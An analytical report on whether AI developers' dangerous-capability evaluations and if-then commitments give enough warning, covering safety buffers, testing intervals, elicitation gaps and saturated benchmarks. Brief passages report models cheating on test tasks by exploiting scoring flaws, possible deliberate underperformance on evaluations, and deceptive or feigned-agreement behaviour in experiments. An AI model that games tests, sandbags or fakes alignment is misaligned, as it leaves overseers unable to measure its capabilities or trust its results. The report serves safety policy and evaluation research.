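# Whether evaluation triggers would fire early enough to prevent an AI catastrophe

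## What are evaluation triggers, and what would count as early enough?

An evaluation trigger is a test result that obliges an AI developer or regulator to act under a rule it set in advance. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models rely on such triggers to manage the risk of catastrophe. They test new models for abilities that could help someone cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and they promise to add protections, or to stop, if they find one. Companies test because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a dangerous new power.

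Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a primer published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. His example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to. A model that gave sound, patient advice to anyone who asked would greatly enlarge that second group.

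A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, in this case whether it can coach a novice through making the weapon. A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance by the developer, above which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards (filters against misuse, monitoring, protection against theft). Karnofsky, who calls this level a tripwire, gives the example of a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model is over the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

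An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if a model crosses the threshold, the company will have a specified safeguard in place or stop. In Karnofsky's version, the company may release such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. It may store the model's weights (the learned parameters, which let anyone with a copy run the model and strip out its restrictions) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them. If it cannot store them that securely, it should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are signs that a model is getting close to the threshold.

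Nobody can test for that threshold directly, because the ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which is quick. Most tests in 2024 were quick ones. These are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but a good score doesn't show whether a model has reached it.

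Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, expected that as models improved, easy tests would stop giving either reassurance or clear signs of danger. He proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, the test could be whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Once a model passes, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous capability, and Karnofsky thinks developers should arguably assume that it may well have it.

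### Where the idea came from

The proposal came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), METR's policy director, Painter, says the group formulated it in early 2023 with advice from the researcher Paul Christiano and others. METR published it that September in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer would state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions continuing would be too dangerous. METR hoped this would appeal to people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous. Those who expected danger soon would get a promise of safeguards, and those who thought the worry premature would have to accept little more than testing. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did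 not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic published its policy in the same month, the first from a company, and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks by March 2026, and they describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. As Pistillo (2025) explains in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, the policies share capability levels that stand in for risk and a promise to reduce the risk, or to pause, once a model reaches them. Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

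### Five dates

Whether a trigger is early enough depends on the order of five dates. In Karnofsky's weapons adviser example, assuming for now that the company tests only for the dangerous capability itself, the first date is when the model acquires that capability in training, whether or not anybody notices. The second is when a test shows it, and the third is when someone with the authority to act decides to do so. The fourth is when the safeguards work, meaning that engineers have built them, installed them and checked that they hold. The fifth is when serious harm becomes possible, because someone with bad intentions could use the model without effective restrictions. Ideally the safeguards work before then, but nothing guarantees that.

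Warning time is the time from the moment the trigger fires (here, the test result) to the moment serious harm becomes possible. Response time is the time needed to confirm the result, decide, and put safeguards in place, so it runs from the test result until the safeguards work. The trigger is early enough if

warning time ≥ response time,

which amounts to saying that the safeguards must work by the date on which serious harm becomes possible.

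Harm counts as possible from the day a malicious person could get the model, even though Karnofsky's novice might need another six months, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Warning time is calculated as if the company had proceeded as it would have if the test had found nothing. Postponing a release is one possible response to the test, so the delay doesn't count as extra warning time.

In a hypothetical example, a company finishes training a model on 1 April and plans to release it on 1 July. Confirming a result and deciding how to respond take one month, and building the safeguards takes four.

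| | Company tests only for the dangerous capability | Company also tests for a weaker, earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 1 May | 1 February, on a less capable version |
| Dangerous capability exists | 1 April | 1 April |
| Decision to act | 1 June | 1 March |
| Safeguards work | 1 October | 1 July |
| Serious harm becomes possible | 1 July | 1 July |
| Warning time | 2 months | 5 months |
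| Response time | 5 months | 5 months |

The company that tests only for the dangerous capability has three months less than it needs. It can still postpone the release until October so that customers never get the unprotected model. Postponement is a quick and effective remedy for harm that depends on release, but it wouldn't stop a thief from copying the weights in May. The company with the earlier test has exactly enough time, so a month's hesitation in February would make it late too.

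### The timing critique and the original reply

A capability test is a lagging indicator, meaning that its result changes only after the capability has changed. If a company tests finished models for a dangerous capability, the danger already exists by the time the company gets a warning, and some of the time available to respond has passed.

Safeguards may not be ready when they are needed. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky wrote that making models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything was an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. METR thought that sufficient protection for the most extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research, might need major advances in basic science, over a long and unpredictable period. So a company could test promptly, report honestly and follow its policy exactly, and still not have safeguards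 in time. Strict enforcement would address the more familiar complaint that the commitments are voluntary and easy to drop, but it would not solve this timing problem.

The problem is worst where harm can happen without release. A model that could sabotage its developer's work or greatly speed up AI research might be dangerous on the developer's own computers. Serious harm could then become possible as soon as the model has the capability, so a test on the finished model would give no warning time.

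Defenders reply that the designers never meant the test thresholds to coincide with the danger. METR's 2023 proposal already called for procedures to catch early warning signs, with the aim of keeping protections ahead of capabilities. Karnofsky's primer describes a "buffer," in which the company acts when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, without waiting until it is clearly present. In this report's terms, the company sets an early-warning threshold below the dangerous capability level, and the gap between the two is the safety buffer. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives several reasons for having one, including that testers may fail at elicitation (getting a model to show everything it can do) and that the developer may want months of notice before the real threshold. In the right-hand column of the table, which includes a buffer, the test result comes two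 months before the dangerous capability exists, so the claim that capability tests can only confirm a danger after the fact does not hold in that case.

Besides setting a buffer, a company can start preparing before a trigger fires. Painter describes the policies as a roadmap of the protections a company will need by the time each capability arrives, and says they have led companies to hire for security and safety work earlier than they otherwise would have. In the example, a company that had begun work on its safeguards the previous autumn might need only two months after the May result to finish them, and would then meet the condition even without an early-warning threshold.

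Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, offers some evidence that this works, though he is an interested party. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of February 2026, he says the old version pushed the company to achieve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) that it would not otherwise have achieved. He also says the urgency disappeared at the next level up, where the requirements were so daunting and abstract that staff had little to aim at.

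The reply assumes that enough time and further training separate the weaker capability from the dangerous one for testers to notice the first and for the company to stop short of the second. If a single new model crosses both thresholds at once, the buffer gives no advance warning. Whether that happens depends on how wide the buffers are and how fast models improve.

### Can a trigger fire too early?

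Lowering an early-warning threshold produces an earlier test result but weaker evidence that anything is wrong, so the decision to act can be delayed by as much as the result was moved earlier. METR recognized from the start that good policies need tests that reliably catch early signs without constant false alarms, and it was not sure that anyone could build them.

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after efforts that included a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent significant risk but late enough for a campaign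 for global action to have realistic prospects.

I would not read this as a failure of the trigger, at least for that response. Anthropic did act, because its rule did not require proof of danger. The grey zone matters much more when the response is very expensive, as a long pause would be, or needs the agreement of governments and competitors. It also makes it easier for a company to avoid the decision. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic admitted its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a higher threshold reached, because doing so would have led to very expensive measures or even a pause. Loose wording makes such avoidance easier. Pistillo cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's framework, which observers could reasonably interpret differently, so even the date on which the trigger fired would be open to argument.

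### Retroactive if-then commitments

Some critics argue from history that early triggers do not lead to action. If somebody in 2020 had listed the developments that should halt AI work until safeguards caught up, the list would plausibly have included an AI that showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or feigned agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done this, or come close to it, and development went on. The critics want companies to act as if they had signed such a commitment in 2020. Since nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate, companies would have to pause at least until safety researchers agreed on them and the safeguards were in place. On this view, it hardly matters whether a model strictly met the 2020 wording, because a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop.

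This is a weak case for an immediate pause. Nobody signed the 2020 list, and it is easy to pick its entries with hindsight. Karnofsky requires a threshold to have a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how a model with that capability would put society at risk. A weak model that behaves deceptively in an experiment might not qualify. The absence of a catastrophe since then also fits the view that the imagined lines were too low.

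But the defenders are arguing for a low threshold. Measured by the five dates, the imagined triggers fired with plenty of time to spare, but nobody decided to act. Real early-warning thresholds could fail in the same way. If the buffer is sound, a model that crosses one will still be fairly harmless, and the people who have to pay for a delay will know that.

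## How much warning do the companies' thresholds leave?

The amount of warning depends on how often the developer tests, as well as on the width of the safety buffer and the pace of progress. A model can cross the early-warning threshold the day after a test and keep improving unnoticed until the next one. Developers that plan for this repeat their tests at a fixed interval, which they can set in months or in effective compute. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a more efficient training method increases it even on the same hardware.

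### How wide a buffer has to be

Suppose that a capability doubles every d months, that the developer tests every T months, and that it needs R months to respond. In the worst case, a model scores just below the early-warning threshold in one test and crosses it immediately afterwards. The next test comes T months later, and the safeguards work R months after that. By then the capability has doubled (T + R)/d times. To keep the model below the danger level until the safeguards work, the developer must set the early-warning threshold lower than the danger level by a factor of at least

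2^((T + R)/d).

If the developer tests every six months and needs six months to respond, the factor is about 3.3 when the capability doubles every seven months, 8 when it doubles every four, and 16 when it doubles every three.

These doubling times come from METR's series of time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A correction in March 2026 cut METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, so the actual doubling time is probably a little longer than 89 days. Two later estimates were about four months, one from the UK AI Security Institute in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and one from Anthropic in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

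Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours. To give a year's warning, the threshold would have to be about 49 hours if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, 20 hours if it doubles every four months and 10 hours if it doubles every three. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so probably no one could tell when a model had crossed the 20-hour threshold.

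Time horizon is only a stand-in for danger. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, and a model that can program for twice as long does not necessarily give twice as much help with a weapon. The formula also assumes steady growth. A dangerous capability might instead stay low while general ability rises, then climb steeply once the model masters the last missing step. A buffer that looked generous on the time-horizon scale could then turn out to be far too narrow. The figures are more useful for comparing one way of working with another:

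| | Doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every 6 months, responds in 6 | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |
| Tests every month, responds in 6 | 2 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Tests every 6 months, responds in 2 | 2.2 | 4 | 6.3 |
| Tests every 6 months, stops development at once | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |

Monthly testing greatly reduces the buffer a developer needs, but with a six-month response and four-month doubling, even continuous testing would require a 2.8-fold buffer. Starting work on safeguards before an evaluation triggers, as defenders of the policies recommend, also reduces the buffer by shortening the response.

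A developer that stops development as soon as a test result crosses the threshold needs a buffer only for the gap between tests, because the model's capability stops growing while the engineers work. A credible promise to pause therefore removes much of the need for a wide buffer. The pause has to cover fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and building better tools around the model, as well as the next large training run, but it does not slow competitors.

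### Google DeepMind's sixfold rule

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, gave numbers for both the interval and the buffer. The company calls its danger thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one of them if it can significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, and another if it could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory.

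Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to use "early warning evaluations", with a pass mark chosen to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. According to a footnote, the company had to be confident that a model would pass these tests before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level.

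The buffer had to be at least as wide as the interval between tests, but it didn't have to be wider. If a company set the pass mark exactly six times below the critical level and tested after every sixfold increase, a model that fell just short of the pass mark on one test would be about to reach the critical level by the next. The company would discover the danger with no time left to respond.

Google DeepMind promised that if a model passed the tests before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or add procedures such as more precise early-warning tests. The buffer allowed only for the time between tests, so the company would need the hold for time to respond.

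Without the hold, the buffer would have to be much wider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains an illustrative case in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computation and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate, effective compute would triple during a six-month response, so a sixfold buffer would have to be eighteenfold. In the same illustration, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in a year. Effective compute would then grow ninefold in six months, and the buffer would have to be 54-fold.

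Stating the interval between tests in compute is useful because the tests come closer together when progress speeds up. A sixfold increase takes about ten months if compute grows ninefold a year and about five months if it grows 81-fold. But people still need as long as before to build and check the safeguards, unless AI speeds up their work too.

Google DeepMind gave no reason for choosing six. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, but it did not explain why a step of that size is small enough.

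Later versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are looser. In February 2025 the company said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Under the 2026 version, staff make a full assessment before a new model's first external release. They repeat it for a later version of the model only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Between full assessments, they run lighter checks on versions that have finished their final stage of training. The company still refers to a "safety buffer", which it may adjust if progress is too fast, but it no longer gives a figure.

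A company may not add safeguards when a model reaches an alert threshold, either. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, its response may include updating the alert threshold. This can be sensible, because models will sometimes reach a cautious threshold too soon. An outsider would need the old and new thresholds and the test results to judge whether the change was justified or merely convenient.

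Google DeepMind also says it may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the critical level, since it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. It applies some safeguards earlier, but any work it postpones until that point starts after the buffer has run out.

The 2026 version does add earlier thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers models that help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on that smaller scale. A model that reaches this level must go through an assessment of the remaining risk, which gives the company a reason to start work before the model reaches the critical level. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the new levels as an improvement but criticises the company's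 reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The definitions do not specify how far a tracked level lies below the critical one.

### Anthropic's change of standard

Anthropic's original promise to pause depended heavily on early warning because, as Williams and Freund describe it, the company had to have safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient protections. To keep the commitment on training, a company has to recognise in a weaker model that the dangerous capability is approaching, early enough to stop training.

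Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Because Anthropic gave up the unconditional pause, the formula must include response time again. With tests every six months, a six-month response and a four-month doubling time, the necessary factor rises from 2.8 to 8.

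In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic also explains why it relies less on tests named in advance. It says it cannot yet be highly specific about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be necessary. It wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. It adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible for AI-driven research.

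A standard of this kind can include a buffer without specifying one, because the duty to act begins when the argument fails, as it did for Anthropic in May 2025. The size of the buffer depends on how strong an argument the reviewers demand, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Outsiders cannot measure this buffer against the speed of progress.

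### OpenAI's two levels and the law

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, High and Critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, includes their definitions. In biology and chemistry, a model at the High level meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create a known threat. A model at the Critical level enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering process without human intervention when connected to laboratory tools.

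A High model must have strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys it and appropriate security while the company is still developing it. A Critical model must have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Reaching High can therefore serve as an early warning for Critical, and the security work required at High shortens the response at Critical. Reaching High gives no advance warning of High itself, though OpenAI has sometimes given one informally. For example, it reported that some models without their safeguards, including its deep research system, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A Critical capability differs in kind from a High one because it opens a new route to severe harm. Nobody knows how many doublings separate the two, so it isn't possible to check whether the gap is wide enough.

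In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. METR quotes Measure 4.1, which requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The measure does not specify how far away that tier should be, so a tier just above the present model's capabilities would satisfy it while giving very little warning. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but lets them decide whether to have several tiers.

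California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This makes a published buffer more credible, but it may also discourage companies from publishing one, because a violation is easier to detect when the company has stated a number.

### A stricter template, and reasons for the numbers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, combines several of these devices. Once its models exceed some low initial thresholds, the developer fully evaluates any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it fully evaluated. It also repeats the evaluation at least every six months, to catch improvements made after training.

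The developer publishes two sets of scores. The first is a set of early-warning scores, below which it is confident that a model has not reached the dangerous capability. The second is its best estimate of how a model with that capability would score. Publishing both would let anyone see the buffer between them.

METR's draft also requires a developer to write a safety case before scaling up a leading model. This is a structured argument, based on evidence, that the next round of training will not take the model past a threshold for which safeguards are missing. A third party has to approve it. To support the case, the developer studies how test results change with training compute and forecasts when its models will reach each threshold. This gives more warning than waiting for the next test, if the dangerous capability grows as predictably as the scores do.

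If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts further development. With tests at most six months apart and about one month before the halt, development could continue for about seven months after the previous test. At a four-month doubling time, that requires a buffer of roughly a factor of 3.4, well below the factor of 8 needed if the developer keeps going during a six-month response.

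METR presents many details as illustrative and warns that its measures for advanced models may not be adequate for the leading companies. It doesn't derive the fourfold step from a response time, and Google DeepMind didn't derive its sixfold step from one either. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison address how often to test. But to judge the warning, a reader also needs to know the distance to the danger level, which is much harder to find in a form that anyone can check.

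In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly, and that companies should use risk modelling to justify each pairing of a threshold with a safeguard. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median framework scored 18 percent overall. On the analysis and evaluation of risk, which includes setting thresholds, the median was 17 percent, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 39 percent.

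The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may have a careful internal calculation that it hasn't published. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison with older industries sets a high standard. Still, a company could publish at least rough estimates of the three quantities in the formula before the science of AI risk matures.

### What if the tests miss the crossing?

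The formula assumes that a test always detects a model that has crossed the early-warning threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens when tests can miss. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity and order the tests along it. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, r, which is high where testers have many good tests and low where they have few. They assume there are no false alarms, so tests for dangers beyond the AI's true level always come out negative. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects, so it is a lower bound on the true level.

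If the threshold is at y* and the AI system has reached the level y, the probability that the testers have missed the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

The chance of a miss shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold, and it shrinks faster where there are more good tests. If it shrinks at a constant rate k, the chance of a miss is exp(−k(y − y*)), where y − y* is how far the system is past the threshold.

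In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems become more dangerous by one unit per time step. One set of tests has four times the detection rate of the other. The better set detects the crossing after half a step on average. The weaker set takes 1.5 steps on average when it detects the crossing, and misses it entirely just under 10 percent of the time. These results imply detection rates of about 2 and 0.5 per time step.

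Bova and colleagues then cut both rates to 0.1 above level 6, to represent evaluators who lack the resources to build harder tests. With this change, the weaker set misses the crossing 40 percent of the time and the better set about 10 percent. If the threshold lies in the thinly tested region, both sets miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time. Testers therefore need sensitive tests just above a threshold, as well as good tests below it, to show that a model has crossed it.

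The same reasoning applies to an early-warning threshold. Suppose that one unit on the scale equals one doubling of capability, that a doubling takes four months, and that the company needs six months to respond. An eightfold buffer is three doublings wide and the response takes up half of it, so the testers have to notice the crossing within 1.5 doublings. Even with continuous testing, the weaker set of tests would miss the crossing until too late in about 47 percent of cases, and the better set in about 5 percent. The rates are invented, but the comparison shows that a buffer wide enough for the response can still fail about half the time if the tests are poor.

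Running the same tests more often would not solve this. In the model, a test that missed a danger keeps missing it until the testers change the test, and new information comes only from new tests or from tests for levels that the AI system has newly reached. Frequent testing shortens the wait between tests, while harder and more varied tests make the next one more likely to detect something. In practice, better elicitation could also help an old test detect a danger it had missed.

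Bova and colleagues recommend starting early and dividing each period's testing budget between tests near models' estimated current level and tests for more severe dangers. Testers who look only just beyond the current estimate will fall further and further behind, since each guess about where to look next rests on an earlier underestimate. Those who look only near a distant threshold can't follow the trend towards it and may be unprepared when a model reaches it. If tests have tended to underestimate new systems and a threshold is near, the paper suggests that governments consider requiring developers to scale up in small steps, which would make a model less likely to jump across the buffer between tests.

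A single scale describes AI systems crudely, since the same system may be dangerous in biology and harmless in cybersecurity. Real tests can also produce false alarms, or at least results that a company under pressure can dismiss as false alarms. Bova and colleagues list such motivated reasoning among the obstacles to effective testing. If a system deliberately did badly on tests, the detection rate would fall at the levels of danger where a miss matters most.

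They also considered whether published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could supply real detection rates, but concluded that the results did not translate into the rates their model needs. A company that sized its buffer carefully around its own response time would still have to add a margin for what its tests miss, and guess how large to make it.

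## Why are capabilities found late?

Developers can overlook a dangerous capability because testers fail to bring it out, the tests are too easy to reveal it, it appears abruptly from one model to the next, or testers have too little time to look for it. Any of these makes the safety buffer narrower than planned. They also make each other worse, since a team with only a few days has little time to try better tools or write harder tests.

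### What testers fail to bring out

A test measures what a model can do with the instructions, tools and extra training that the testers gave it. If someone later finds better ones, the same model can do more, and the old result understates the danger.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, put improvements of this kind on a common scale. They collected published results on tool use, prompting, choosing the best of several answers, generating better training data, and scaffolding (software that breaks a task into steps and lets the model work through them). For each improvement they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same rise in performance. If giving a model a web browser raises its benchmark score as much as training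 it with five times the computation would, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is five.

Most of the improvements had a gain of more than five, and some had more than twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it. Google DeepMind's original buffer was a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is nearly the same measure as these gains. A single ordinary improvement discovered after the test could have used up most of that buffer, and two that worked well together could have exceeded it.

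These estimates came from other researchers' benchmark results, and an improvement that helps with one task may do nothing for another. Developers have also built many of the methods into their models and products since 2023, so the estimates are a poor guide to how much more a current model could be improved.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness (the program that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory) and 99.9 percent with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI quoted the higher score at the launch. If a developer had set a threshold at 80 percent, the choice of harness would have decided whether the trigger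 fired.

METR found smaller effects when it moved its time-horizon tests to a new software platform in January 2026 and ran five models on the same tasks on both platforms. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes on the old platform and 78 on the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR concluded that o3 and an older model, GPT-4o, depended somewhat on the setup, although all the differences were within its wide confidence intervals.

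Everyday tools may matter more. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the change in what AI could do between April and December 2025 to Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their models. It criticizes METR for not testing models with them, though METR lists both among the setups it chooses from. The post relies on what any software engineer would have noticed, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. But if it is roughly right, a capability test in April 2025 would have missed much of what the same model could do by the end of the year.

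Elicitation also fails if a model deliberately does worse than it can. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks for this on OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out as it worked, which helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Both checks rely on information that the developer must supply, and the first works only for tasks on which the model needs to write out its reasoning.

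### Tests that are too easy

A test can't measure ability beyond its hardest tasks. This didn't matter much when models were weak, because developers only needed to show that scores were low. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer, for *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that companies implicitly relied on low scores to justify releasing their models.

Models soon stopped getting low scores. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in 2023, and models matched human performance on it within a year. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview could correct errors in laboratory instructions with 75 percent accuracy, compared with about 79 percent for human experts with internet access. When models score that high, a quick test no longer gives any reassurance, which is the problem that led Karnofsky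 to propose limit evals.

METR's time-horizon tests reached their limit a year later. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, fits a curve to the model's success rate at different lengths, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The fit needs enough tasks that the model often fails. METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but still had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more out of 228. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR estimated the length of the rest.

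In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It could only estimate the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", and it considers its measurements above that level unreliable.

The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR published in June, were even less certain, and METR did not consider them robust. It estimated the horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring to get credit without doing the work. If testers count such a run as a failure, they may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. If they count it as a success, they may credit the model with an ability it doesn't have. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings.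 At four months per doubling, that is a year and a half of progress, far longer than any response time a buffer has to allow for.

Measurements below the ceiling are uncertain too. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that errors in estimated task lengths could be inflating leading models' 50 percent time horizons. Correcting them would cut the horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out any cut from zero to 60 percent. Results can also vary widely between sets of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 37.7 hours on unusual machine-learning problems, compared with about 12 hours on METR's tasks. If a company had set an early-warning threshold of 20 hours, Opus 4.6 would have far exceeded it on the WeirdML tasks but fallen well short of it on METR's.

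Hacking tests have topped out as well. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests models' ability to exploit security flaws, and 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. It can't show whether the model could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, which is one way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In its post on the preparations for Astra, OpenAI says it combined automated benchmarks with assessments by experts, and it classified the model as Critical before release. So a trigger can still fire after a test has topped out, but the decision then depends on people's judgment, which is slower and harder for outsiders to check.

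METR has since built harder tests. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research and development (R&D) "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer ones and more open-ended ones, in which success depends on judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

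These results are reassuring about AI-driven research, but they also mean that testing is harder to speed up. Models can't yet take over the work of writing harder tests, and people have to grade any task that lacks a checkable answer. This matters most for capabilities such as choosing a research direction, which developers would like to measure before a model can do it well.

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, thinks the benchmarks instead overstate what models can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.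 If he is right, a threshold based on time horizon would tend to fire too early, because real work is messier than a benchmark.

METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs and that its time estimates are probably longer than an expert already familiar with the work would need. But Naam's comparison concerns research inside AI companies. Hackers usually find out at once whether a break-in worked, so hacking resembles the tidy tasks on which models do best. A developer using the same time-horizon chart for both could therefore get an exaggerated warning about AI-driven research and a late warning about hacking.

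### Did Mythos Preview jump ahead?

Even a good test gives little warning if a model is much more capable than the last one its developer tested. The best-known recent case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. By one calculation, Anthropic made more than eight months' progress in those two months.

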